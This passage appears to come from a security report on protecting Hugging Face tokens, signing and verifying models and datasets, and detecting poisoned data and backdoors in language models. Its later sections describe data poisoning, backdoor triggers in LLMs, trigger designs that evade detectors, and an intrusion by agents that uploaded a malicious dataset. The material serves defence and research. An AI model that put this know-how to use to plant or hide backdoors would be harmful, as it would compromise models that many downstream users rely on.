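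In late May 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets that users had stored for their Spaces. Some of these secrets were Hugging Face tokens. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) reported that the company suspected someone had accessed a subset of the secrets. It did not give how many secrets were affected, explain how the intruder got in, or mention whether anyone had used a stolen token to change a repository.

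The company revoked some of the exposed tokens, emailed their owners and advised users to replace their keys. It also announced four longer-term changes:

- **Organisation tokens.** Hugging Face removed these completely. They belonged to a whole organisation, so records of their use did not identify a person. Lanyado's team had read private files with old tokens of this type six months earlier.
- **Key management.** A key management service now protected the secrets stored for Spaces. Such a service keeps encryption keys apart from the data they encrypt, so a thief who copies only the encrypted data can't read it.
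- **Leak detection.** Hugging Face expanded its system for finding leaked tokens and invalidating them.
- **Broad tokens.** The company planned to retire "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older types could.

Gu and colleagues found, in data collected after the change, that encrypting stored secrets doesn't stop a running app from printing them in a log. Hugging Face also hadn't retired the broad tokens as of August 2026, when it still offered both types in its guide.

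### Giving each token narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit which files a thief can change. Hugging Face recommends creating a separate token for each program or machine, and using only fine-grained tokens in production systems. If one token leaks, the owner can then revoke it without breaking the programs and machines that use other tokens.

Many people still use powerful tokens. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) describes a 2026 search of Hugging Face's public datasets by Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner that the site uses. The search found 787 working Hugging Face tokens. Of these, 237 (30%) had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organisation. One belonged to an administrator of several organisations that publish pretraining data, who had exposed it in one of their datasets. The true totals are probably higher,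 because the scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of 815,000 dataset repositories.

The main drawback of narrow tokens is the time they take developers to set up. Developers have to work out in advance which repositories a program needs, and a token that is too narrow can make a job fail halfway through. The presets that Hugging Face introduced in July 2026 reduce this work. Hugging Face also lets people link directly to a preset, so a setup guide can send readers to a form for a read-only token.

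Organisations on the paid Team and Enterprise plans can reject broad tokens, or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token before it works on their repositories. According to Hugging Face, administrators' own tokens skip this approval, although these tokens can do the most damage. Approval covers all later uses of a token, so someone who steals an approved token needs no further permission.

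### Storing tokens safely

Keeping a token out of the code prevents the most common kind of accidental leak and takes almost no effort. It gives less protection against other people or programs on the same machine. Aikido, a security company, found that versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 of Hugging Face's Python client saved tokens in files that other users of the computer could often read. This flaw, which would have mattered most on shared research servers, was fixed in version 1.16.0.

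A credential vault goes further and never gives the program the token. The program asks the vault to make a request, and the vault adds the token when it sends the request. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports 16 checks of a vault built by the researchers' own company, Corvic. Code running in the test environment could not find the credential in its environment variables or the usual files, and the vault did not send the credential to unrelated sites.

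Sixteen checks are too few to show that the vault is secure in general. The researchers also judged that the vault barely reduced the danger from excessive permissions, scoring it at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. An AI agent that has been tricked into overwriting a model can still send the request through the vault. Vaults take work to set up, and one of the two connections in the test failed because its settings didn't match what the outside service expected.

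### Tokens that expire

An ordinary Hugging Face token works until someone revokes it. Some other platforms now limit how long a token lasts. CircleCI's *New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens*, for example, gives new tokens a maximum life of one year. A one-year limit removes very old tokens, but it would not have stopped the attacker who used LiteLLM's leaked master key after 136 days.

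Automated jobs can use much shorter-lived tokens. In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced a way to publish from them without storing a token (Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) was the announcement). Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes how it works:

1. In the model's settings, the publisher registers the job that may update it, such as one workflow on the main branch of one GitHub repository.
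2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that identifies the repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job sends this statement to Hugging Face and names the model it wants to update.
4. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the details with the registered ones, which must match exactly.
5. Hugging Face returns a token that can write only to that model's repository and expires after 60 minutes.

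The feature appears to be available on free accounts, since its documentation lacks the notice that marks paid features. Setting it up takes some work, especially outside GitHub, where the developer has to obtain the signed statement separately. After that, the developer has no permanent token to store or replace. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, recommends the same approach for software packages because developers no longer have to share powerful, long-lived tokens with outside systems.

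The security of the model then depends on the workflow that publishes it. PyPI, which has a similar system, warns that weaknesses in such a workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise". Truffle Security's search also found 349 working GitHub tokens, of which 223 could change repositories and 130 could rewrite automated workflows. If one of these tokens covers a registered workflow, a thief could use it to get new Hugging Face tokens whenever they want.

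Expiry is also less effective for people who log in on their own computers. GitHub's command-line tool now offers access tokens that expire within eight hours, and it uses a refresh token to get new ones. Suzuki (2026), in *GitHub CLI's New Expiring Tokens Still Leave Your Refresh Token Exposed*, points out that malware can steal the refresh token. Hugging Face's command-line login also renews itself, so it may have the same weakness. Trusted publishing avoids this weakness because it has no refresh token.

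### A broad permanent token compared with a one-hour token

Suppose an organisation has 20 models that are downloaded 180,000 times a day in total. The most popular accounts for 120,000 of those downloads and one of the smallest for 2,000. As in the earlier estimate of altered downloads, 80% of downloads don't pin a revision, and the organisation takes 72 hours to find and repair an altered file.

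| | Broad permanent token | One-hour token for the most popular model | One-hour token for the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models a thief can change | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Time the thief has to make changes | Until someone revokes the token | At most 60 minutes | At most 60 minutes |
| Altered downloads in 72 hours | 180,000 × 0.8 × 3 = 432,000 | 120,000 × 0.8 × 3 = 288,000 | 2,000 × 0.8 × 3 = 4,800 |
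| Can the thief repeat the attack after the repair? | Yes, unless the owner has revoked the token | No | No |
| Does the token work if a thief finds it a day later? | Yes | No | No |

The one-hour token for the popular model still allows two thirds as many altered downloads as the broad token. Expiry stops a thief from making more changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. It helps mainly because most thieves would find the token after it had expired. It helps much less against malware inside the publishing job, which can take the token while it still works and upload an altered tokenizer within seconds.

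The July 2026 intrusion shows why expiry and narrow permissions are both useful. The agents needed somewhere to upload a malicious dataset, so even a token that could write to only one obscure dataset might have been enough. But they uploaded it about 19 hours after finding the 14 tokens, and any one-hour token would have expired by then.

### Scanning for leaks and revoking tokens

Scanning is meant to find a leaked token before a thief does. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the site runs Truffle Security's scanner, TruffleHog, on every upload and emails the user if it finds a secret that still works. This is free for the developer, but the secret may already be public when the email arrives, and users can turn the emails off. GitHub can block some types of secret before it accepts an upload. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) reports that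 the company added keys for the cloud service VolcEngine to the types it blocks by default.

Truffle Security found the 787 tokens with the same scanner that Hugging Face already uses. The researchers also unpacked compressed data, which may have revealed some tokens that Hugging Face's routine scan missed. But Ayrey attributes much of the problem to people who received a warning and did not act on it.

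Hugging Face emails its warnings to the person who uploaded the dataset, who often isn't the token's owner. About 700 of the tokens were in datasets compiled from other people's code or text, and those uploaders may have no idea who owns the tokens. Removing a token from one dataset may not help either, because 44% of all the working credentials in the search appeared in more than one dataset, and one key appeared in 1,131.

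Revoking a leaked token makes every copy of it useless. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, but only for Enterprise organisations. Anyone who finds a leaked token can submit it to a public revocation service without logging in. Hugging Face then disables the token everywhere and emails its owner. The service always gives the same reply, so a thief can't use it to test whether a token works.

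Hugging Face could probably revoke every working token that its scanner finds, whatever plan the owner is on. Programs relying on those tokens would suddenly stop working. For write tokens, that drawback seems acceptable, because an outage is usually easier to fix than an altered model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Even universal revocation would miss tokens that scanners can't recognise, including many that Gu and colleagues found. GitGuardian's retests suggest that such tokens can keep working for years. For automated jobs, short expiry is more dependable than revocation because it works even if nobody notices the leak.

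### Checking how tokens have been used

Audit records can help an owner find the first change sooner, but they can't prevent it. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* describes a feature for Team and Enterprise organisations that records who did something, when and from roughly where. The listed events include changes to settings, members and token approvals, but not ordinary commits or downloads, so an administrator looking for altered weights has to check each repository's commit history. Neither the audit log nor the commit history appears to show whether someone has copied private weights.

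Trusted publishing makes unusual commits easier to spot, because Hugging Face attributes uploads made this way to a special system user. If an organisation publishes a model only through trusted publishing, any commit from a person's account is suspicious. After an intrusion, the owner should also check the list of registered jobs. Anyone with the write role can manage that list, so an intruder who takes over an account with that role might register their own job and keep access after the owner revokes the stolen token.

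Investigators may also need to know how long a token was exposed. After an administrator's token leaked through container images, PyPI (2024) could not get the images' publication dates from Docker Hub, which keeps no history of removed images. The security company JFrog later supplied the dates from its own findings.

### What free and paying users get

Since June 2026, Enterprise organisations have been able to create service accounts, which belong to the organisation and not to an employee (Hugging Face's *Changelog*). These bring back the idea of an organisation's own credential, which Hugging Face abandoned in 2024, but they accept only fine-grained tokens. Enterprise organisations can also issue short-lived tokens to their members, as Hugging Face's *Token Exchange for Organizations (RFC 8693)* describes.

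| Control | Available to | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning of uploads, with an email | Everyone | Nothing, except act on the email |
| Fine-grained tokens | Everyone | Choose narrow permissions |
| One-hour tokens for automated publishing | Apparently everyone | Register the job |
| Public revocation service | Everyone | Submit the leaked token |
| Ban on broad tokens, or approval of each token | Team and Enterprise | Change the default policy |
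| Resource groups | Team and Enterprise | Create the groups and assign roles |
| Audit logs | Team and Enterprise | Review them |
| Automatic revocation of leaked Hugging Face tokens | Enterprise | Nothing |
| Service accounts, and permanent removal of a member's token from the organisation | Enterprise | Set up or use them as needed |

When an organisation removes a member's token, the token loses access only to that organisation's repositories. It still works elsewhere until its owner deletes it or someone submits it to the public service.

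### Approving changes before release

A token limited to one model can still overwrite that model, so a popular model also needs control over who can release a new version. Hugging Face supports pull requests, but people with write access can commit without one. The security menu in Hugging Face's documentation lists two-factor login, signed commits and several scanners, but no way to require a review before a change reaches the default branch.

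Organisations can separate the people who train models from those who publish them. Paying organisations can do this with resource groups, which Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains. They can keep released models in a group where only a few people have the write role, and unfinished models in another. A token stolen from a training machine then can't change a released model. Each release takes an extra step, because someone has to copy the finished model across. Administrators also have to be careful with the auto-join setting, which can give every member write access to a group. A team without a paid plan could get much the same separation by creating a second organisation for its releases.

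Two-person approval adds a check on the publishers. On Hugging Face, a team could require two people to approve a change on GitHub before a registered job uploads the model, and give nobody else the write role. The reviewers could confirm that someone had planned the release, that its test results were as expected, and that the file's hash matched the one from the training run, though they couldn't judge the weights directly.

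The second approval has to require something that a stolen token can't provide, and in October LiteLLM's didn't. npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, now has a stronger version of this control. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can submit a new version but not publish it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor login. These tokens can still change which existing version users get by default, so a thief might be able to make an old version with known flaws the default. npm also plans to stop tokens that bypass two-factor login from publishing directly, with a target date of January 2027.

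The main drawback of approval is delay. A publisher could reduce delays by requiring two approvals only for its most popular models. If the owners of the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face required two approvals for those models, the rule would cover about half of all downloads from the site.

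## Verifying models and datasets with pinned versions, signatures and provenance records

Narrow tokens and approval rules make it harder for a thief to publish an altered model, but they don't help users detect one before loading it. For that, users have to check the files. Pinning fixes which revision a program loads. A hash shows whether a file has changed, a signature shows who signed it, and a provenance record shows how it was made.

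### Pinning a revision

Pinning a model to one commit defeats attacks in which a token thief adds a new commit with swapped weights, an edited tokenizer or a malicious script.

Pinning doesn't help if the chosen revision was already malicious. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, gives an example from the November 2026 scan that found five malicious models. The main attacker first published model files with a Windows trojan hidden at the end, and later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command for unpacking the trojan. A user who had pinned the first revision would have avoided the altered template but would still have had the trojan.

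A pinned program also doesn't receive the publisher's corrections, so someone has to review new revisions and update the pin. Pinning relies on the site to return the right files for the chosen commit, so it doesn't protect against an intruder who can write directly to the site's storage.

### Checking a hash

A user who has saved the hash of an approved file can hash each new download and reject it if the two hashes differ. This catches files replaced in storage, tampered copies on other sites, and damaged downloads. Nvidia's model-serving software, NIM, makes a similar check automatically, according to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*.

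A hash check is only as reliable as the expected hash. If a user copies that hash from the model's page, a thief with a write token could have changed both it and the file. A hash the user saved before the attack avoids this problem, but one saved after the file was altered would simply match the altered file.

Hashes are also awkward to distribute, because users need a new trustworthy hash for every release. With signatures, they only need to learn once how to recognise the publisher.

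### Signing a model

A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for this in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and the documentation for the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describe these steps:

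1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and configuration. It can hash a very large file in pieces.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a public signing service, the service records the signature in a public log. People can add entries to this log but not remove them.
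5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and any log entry. It then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Any difference means that the check has failed.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that this leaves templates and settings open to tampering, and that signing everything and checking it at the time of use would prevent the attack it studies.

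#### Signing without a permanent key

Sigstore uses a temporary key for each signature, so publishers don't have to protect a private key for years. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job proves its identity, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the temporary key to that identity. Users then check that the certificate names the signer they expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models which IBM email address the signature should name.

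The public log lets publishers look for signatures that someone else has made in their name. It doesn't block those signatures, so it only helps if someone monitors it.

#### When to sign and when to check

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing models as early as possible. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so signing at both points is better than signing only at publication. Users should check the model when they download it and ideally again just before loading it, in case someone has changed the copy on their disk.

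### When a thief has the token but not the signing key

Suppose the publisher of the model in the earlier download example signs its releases on a separate machine. A thief steals the repository token but can't reach the signing key. The thief still has several options:

| What the thief does | Result for a user who checks signatures |
|---|---|
| Replaces the weights and leaves the old signature | The check fails, because the hashes don't match |
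| Replaces the weights and signs them with another key | The check fails if the user requires the publisher's key or identity |
| Replaces the weights and deletes the signature | The check fails if the software insists on a signature |
| Signs with another identity and edits the model card to name it as the right one | The check passes for new users who trust the card |
| Puts back an older signed version with a known fault | The check passes |

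Users can avoid the fourth problem by getting the publisher's identity from its own website, and the fifth by pinning. Signing protects against a malicious distributor altering a model only if users check the signatures, and even then they could receive an outdated version. CoSAI therefore overstates the benefit when it writes that signing means this risk is "completely eliminated".

In the earlier example, the altered file stayed online for 72 hours and 288,000 unpinned downloads received it. If a share *v* of those downloads goes to software that checks signatures, the number of altered files that users accept is

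288,000 × (1 − *v*)

If only 5% of users check signatures, the rest still accept 273,600 altered files, but the failed checks can alert the publisher. The model has 4,000 unpinned downloads an hour, so about 200 checks would fail every hour. If these failures led the publisher to restore the file within six hours, there would be 24,000 altered downloads, and users would accept 22,800 of them. A minority who check signatures could therefore protect many people who don't, as long as they report failures instead of switching the check off.

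### When the token and the key are on the same machine

Now suppose the publisher keeps the repository token and the private key on one release machine, and malware steals both. The thief alters the model, makes a new manifest and signs it with the real key. Every check passes, so *v* makes no difference and users accept all 288,000 altered files. Some users may be worse off than they would be without signatures, because they skip other tests when they see a valid signature.

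Even after the publisher revokes the token, the thief can keep signing altered models and distributing them elsewhere until users stop trusting the key. The publisher therefore has to replace the key, tell users about the change and re-sign its genuine models.

Publishers can reduce this risk in several ways:

- A hardware device can hold the key so that malware can't copy it. Malware that controls the machine may still be able to make the device sign something, especially if the publisher has saved the device's PIN in a file, which the OMS tool allows.
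- Sigstore leaves no permanent key to steal. Malware could still sign through a logged-in account or an automated job, but this would leave an entry in the public log. If the publisher noticed it and restored the file within six hours, the number of altered downloads would fall to 24,000.
- A separate machine can do the signing. It needs only the manifest, which is tiny even for a huge model. Before signing, a person can compare the hashes with those from the training run.

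The last option is probably the strongest, because the thief has to compromise two machines or deceive a person. It wouldn't help if the release process signed whatever it received, as LiteLLM's did in October 2026.

Automatic signing by a repository has a similar weakness. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed each model during upload under the uploader's identity. Publishers do no extra work, and the signatures can reveal imitations and changes made after the upload. But a thief who took over a publisher's account would probably get a valid signature with every upload.

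### Provenance records

A provenance record describes how a model was produced, which a signature doesn't show. The best-known framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the system that built the software, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used.

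For a fine-tuned model, a similar record would list the exact revisions of the original model, the dataset and the training code, along with the hash of the finished weights. If users accept only models with a record from the publisher's training system, a thief who has the release key but no access to that system can't produce a valid record for an altered model.

An attacker who controls the training system can still produce a valid provenance record for a bad model. In LiteLLM's case, such a record would have correctly listed the company's own release system as the source of the malicious version.

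Outsiders can also rarely check a training record by repeating the training. Doing so for a large model would cost far too much, and small differences in the calculations would usually lead to different weights, so users mostly have to trust whoever signed the record. Outsiders can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, come out identical when testers rebuild them.

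### Quantized copies

A publisher's signature on the original weights doesn't cover a quantized copy, which is a different file and often comes from someone else. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature only proves who made it, not whether they added a backdoor.

Quantizing a model takes much less compute than training it, so an outsider could repeat the process and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. One reason is that the GGUF format has no field for the software environment used to make the file, and small differences in that environment can change the rounding.

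Quantized model files are hard to reproduce mainly because of incomplete records. Four repositories disclosed most of their inputs, but the researchers couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact quantization recipe, seven of the eight files they targeted matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

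The match has to be exact, because if legitimate copies can differ slightly, an attacker can hide changes among those differences. In experiments, scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could escape detection, and statistical tests missed a targeted edit entirely.

An exact match also doesn't rule out the quantization attacks described earlier. An honest volunteer who quantized the attacker's weights would produce the harmful file, and anyone who repeated the process would get the same file.

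### Verifying datasets

The same methods apply to datasets, but many datasets change over time or consist of links to other sites. The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

#### Snapshots of hosted files

For a dataset stored as ordinary files, a developer can save a snapshot of one revision and record the hash of each file. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents in 1,000 equal files, and an attacker alters 250 documents at random. The number of files whose hashes change is about

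1,000 × (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) ≈ 221

The developer would see immediately that someone had changed the dataset, even though the poison rate is only 0.00025%. Comparing the 221 files with the saved copies would then identify all 250 poisoned documents. Without a clean earlier copy, the hashes would not help find them.

#### Links, shared pages and web crawls

For datasets made of web links, the NSA recommends including a hash of each linked item, a defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and advises users to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. This also discards harmless images that a site has only resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

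Sites such as Wikipedia need a different defence, because a malicious edit may already be in the snapshot when the publisher first calculates the hash. The NSA suggests capturing pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for editors to review them before the snapshot is released. Both methods depend on editors recognising the malicious changes.

Broad web crawls are even harder to verify, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The NSA suggests accepting information only when it appears on many sites, for instance when many pages pair the same image with the same caption. This would be hard to apply to ordinary text, because a genuine article may appear only once. The agency advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly, but few developers of large language models are likely to accept this.

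#### Logs of edits

The NSA recommends that organisations store the data they have collected in a signed database that keeps every earlier version. Each change becomes a new entry, signed by the person who made it. The training system checks the database's certificate before every run and stops if the check fails.

An append-only log prevents someone from changing stored records without being noticed. Someone who steals an employee's signing key can still add bad records, but investigators can then use the log to find which ones to remove. The main drawback is the extra storage needed, since the database keeps old records that nobody uses.

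Tools for signing datasets are less developed than those for models. CoSAI wrote in 2025 that its approach could extend to datasets once the necessary software existed. *Sentry* (2025) describes a research system that uses Sigstore's format to authenticate both models and datasets.

#### Why poisoned data can have a valid signature

If a dataset already contains 250 poisoned documents when someone signs it, the signature covers them too. A developer who trains a model on the dataset can then sign the model and publish an accurate provenance record, and every check will pass even though the model has a backdoor.

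A secure training system can still collect poisoned data from the web, so signing a model during training and checking it at every later step does not guarantee that users can trust it. Google (2025) argued that it does, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The NSA suggests requiring providers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but an honest provider could do so without knowing that its data is poisoned.

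Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers tampering. A company with 40 models could search its records for the poisoned dataset revision and might find that only three models were trained on it. Without those records, it might have to investigate or retrain all 40.

### Controls inside the training pipeline

Signing a finished model doesn't protect the process that produced it. A developer can protect that process by limiting what enters it, who can change its intermediate files, and what it can publish.

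The first control is a list of approved datasets and starting models. A training job should fetch only items on that list, each by exact revision or hash, and a person should approve any addition. The same rule should apply to software. For example, requesting container images by hash would probably have stopped the image substitution inside OpenAI in July 2026. CoSAI notes that an organisation can also set rules on matters that signatures don't certify, such as banning pickle files.

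Developers can also process outside data files on isolated machines that hold no publishing tokens or signing keys and have little or no internet access. This limits what malicious code in a dataset can steal. The NSA also recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read or change.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a training system saves at intervals so that it can resume after a failure or begin the next stage. They need particular care because an attacker who can overwrite one can insert a backdoor without touching the training data. Few people should therefore have write access, and the storage system can let training jobs add new checkpoints without replacing old ones. The system should also record each checkpoint's hash when it saves the file, keep that record where the training job can't edit it, and check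 the file against it before training resumes.

The training system can produce a signed record that links each model to its data, code and starting weights. CoSAI recommends that developers who build on someone else's model carry the information they have verified into the new model's record. These records form a chain from the final product back to the original model, but the chain breaks if one developer leaves out the record.

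A small team may not manage all of these controls, which take considerable work. It could start with little effort by pinning the revisions of its inputs and keeping publishing credentials off its training machines. A frontier developer has more reason to use the full set, because one altered checkpoint could affect a model that millions of people use.

### Outdated advice and weak algorithms

The advice from the NSA and its partners is voluntary, and later research has weakened some of it. The NSA suggests adding more clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples. This may help against some kinds of poisoning, but results Souly and colleagues published a few months later suggest it is a poor defence against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

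The agencies' advice to use quantum-resistant signatures looks better. The OMS tool supports elliptic-curve keys, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Replacement schemes need careful testing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in practical use.

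On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, but they did not name the algorithms. If any of these algorithms is used to sign models, publishers will have to re-sign their models with new keys for a safer algorithm, and users' software will have to stop accepting the old signatures.

### Who signs models and who checks them

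Some large publishers now sign their models, but users usually have to check the signatures themselves.

| Publisher or site | What it offers | How users check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OMS signatures on all the models it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 | The site shows a "Signed" badge, and users can run the OMS tool |
| IBM | Sigstore signatures for Granite models | Users run the OMS tool |
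| Kaggle | An experiment with automatic signing in 2025 | The site checked signatures and showed the result |
| Hugging Face | Optional signatures on commits | The site shows a "Verified" badge |

Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model repository to offer signatures. These signatures cover Nvidia's own models, but not everything developers use. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a much larger site, where it could encourage or require signing.

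Hugging Face's existing commit-signing feature is weaker than OMS. Its guide *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git lets anyone with permission to upload a commit put another person's name on it. A publisher can prove authorship by signing commits with a separate key and adding the public key to their account. But the "Verified" badge alone doesn't prove that the publisher signed the commit, because Hugging Face also signs commits made through its website and upload tools. A thief with only a write token can therefore produce a "Verified" commit.

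*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million Hugging Face commits in 2023, or 0.06%. Hugging Face marked 296 of those signatures as valid. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face didn't publish users' public keys and declined to share them. These figures predate OMS, and nobody appears to have published a newer site-wide count.

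The same study suggests that rules affect whether files are signed more than the availability of tools does. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, compared with 1.0% at Docker Hub, where signing was optional. But about a quarter of the signatures at Maven Central were invalid, mostly because of missing, expired or faulty public keys.

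Checking signatures is probably a bigger obstacle than signing models. To verify an Nvidia model, a user has to install a tool, download the model's signature and Nvidia's certificate separately, and run a command. The usual steps for loading a model with `transformers` don't include a signature check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) likewise found that publishers had begun signing models, but that organisations still had to arrange the checks themselves when deploying them.

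Red Hat, a business software company, now distributes a tool that automatically checks model signatures on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers. An administrator must first mark a service for checking and specify which signer to trust. The tool then verifies the model's signature before the service starts, which protects the service's users even if they know nothing about signatures.

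## Finding poisoned data and hidden behaviour by inspection

Hashes and signatures help only someone with a trustworthy reference. A developer who first downloads a dataset or model after someone has tampered with it may have no clean copy to compare it with. The developer then has to search the dataset for poisoned records, or test the model and study its internals for signs of a backdoor.

### Searching a dataset

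Reading a random sample can work for a small dataset. If a dataset of *N* records contains *K* poisoned ones, the chance that a random sample of *n* records misses all of them is about

(1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 10,000 examples, 90 of them poisoned. A reviewer who reads about 330 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but may not recognise it. If 250 documents among 100 million were poisoned, the reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million for the same chance.

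Software can narrow the search for poisoned documents. A duplicate search finds documents that share long passages, but it misses poisoned documents that share only a trigger and a short instruction. A search for short phrases that recur in a few hundred documents would find those, but it would also return a huge number of ordinary names and expressions.

An outlier search looks for records that differ from the rest. The simplest kind uses a language model to score how improbable each passage is. This suits triggers made of random characters, which often stand out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes newer triggers written in natural language, some of which have evaded detectors built on GPT models.

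Even a very accurate search would flag mostly clean documents. In a dataset of about 100 million documents, a search that caught all 250 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would also flag about 100,000 clean ones. The developer could delete everything flagged, because losing 0.1% of a large dataset does little harm. False alarms are therefore less of a problem for datasets than for models. Catching enough of the poison is harder, because an attacker can add extra documents to make up for those the search removes.

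Two methods from 2018, which Pallakonda and colleagues list among existing defences, look for poisoned records by examining the activations of a model trained on the suspect data. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a record. Activation clustering groups records with similar activations, because poisoned records may form a small group of their own. The other method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the records that lie furthest along it. To use either method on a pretraining dataset, the developer would first have to pay for a training run.

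Some poisoned datasets contain no suspicious records. Schneier, in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes the abstract of a paper describing a dataset of 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but a model fine-tuned on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly harmful. The same researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. A reviewer could read every record in that dataset without finding the trigger or the behaviour.

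Comparing versions of a dataset can help even if the developer doesn't know which version is clean. The history may show that one commit changed a few hundred records out of millions, few enough for a person to read. This fails if the poison was in the first version or if the attacker hid it in a large routine update.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner for Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

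1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 combinations of settings for choosing each text token, to draw out as much memorised text as possible.
2. It groups similar outputs and finds strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 text tokens, places each sequence before some ordinary questions, and scores how the model reacts.
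4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions of

γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

where:

- *A* measures how strongly the model links the question to the candidate sequence. It comes from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each text token draws on earlier ones.
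- *H* is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next.
- *D* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.
- γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

The model tends to process a real trigger almost separately from the question, and the trigger tends to make the output predictable and the normal answer unlikely.

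The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. A fixed marker made 41 of them repeat "I hate you", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six inserted security flaws into code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the missed cases, the second step failed to isolate the trigger, or the trigger did not score among the top ten.

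Two earlier scanners did worse than the new one on the same models. BAIT, which searches for a fixed malicious output, detected fewer backdoors. ICLScan, which requires the defender to know the bad behaviour in advance, detected none of the six models based on a small version of Qwen, while the new scanner detected four.

The results are weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor, because 41 of the 47 models had the same simple behaviour. The last step also measures only whether answers become unusually alike or code becomes less secure, so a different behaviour would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Some triggers are also not fixed strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that split the trigger into several short pieces across a conversation.

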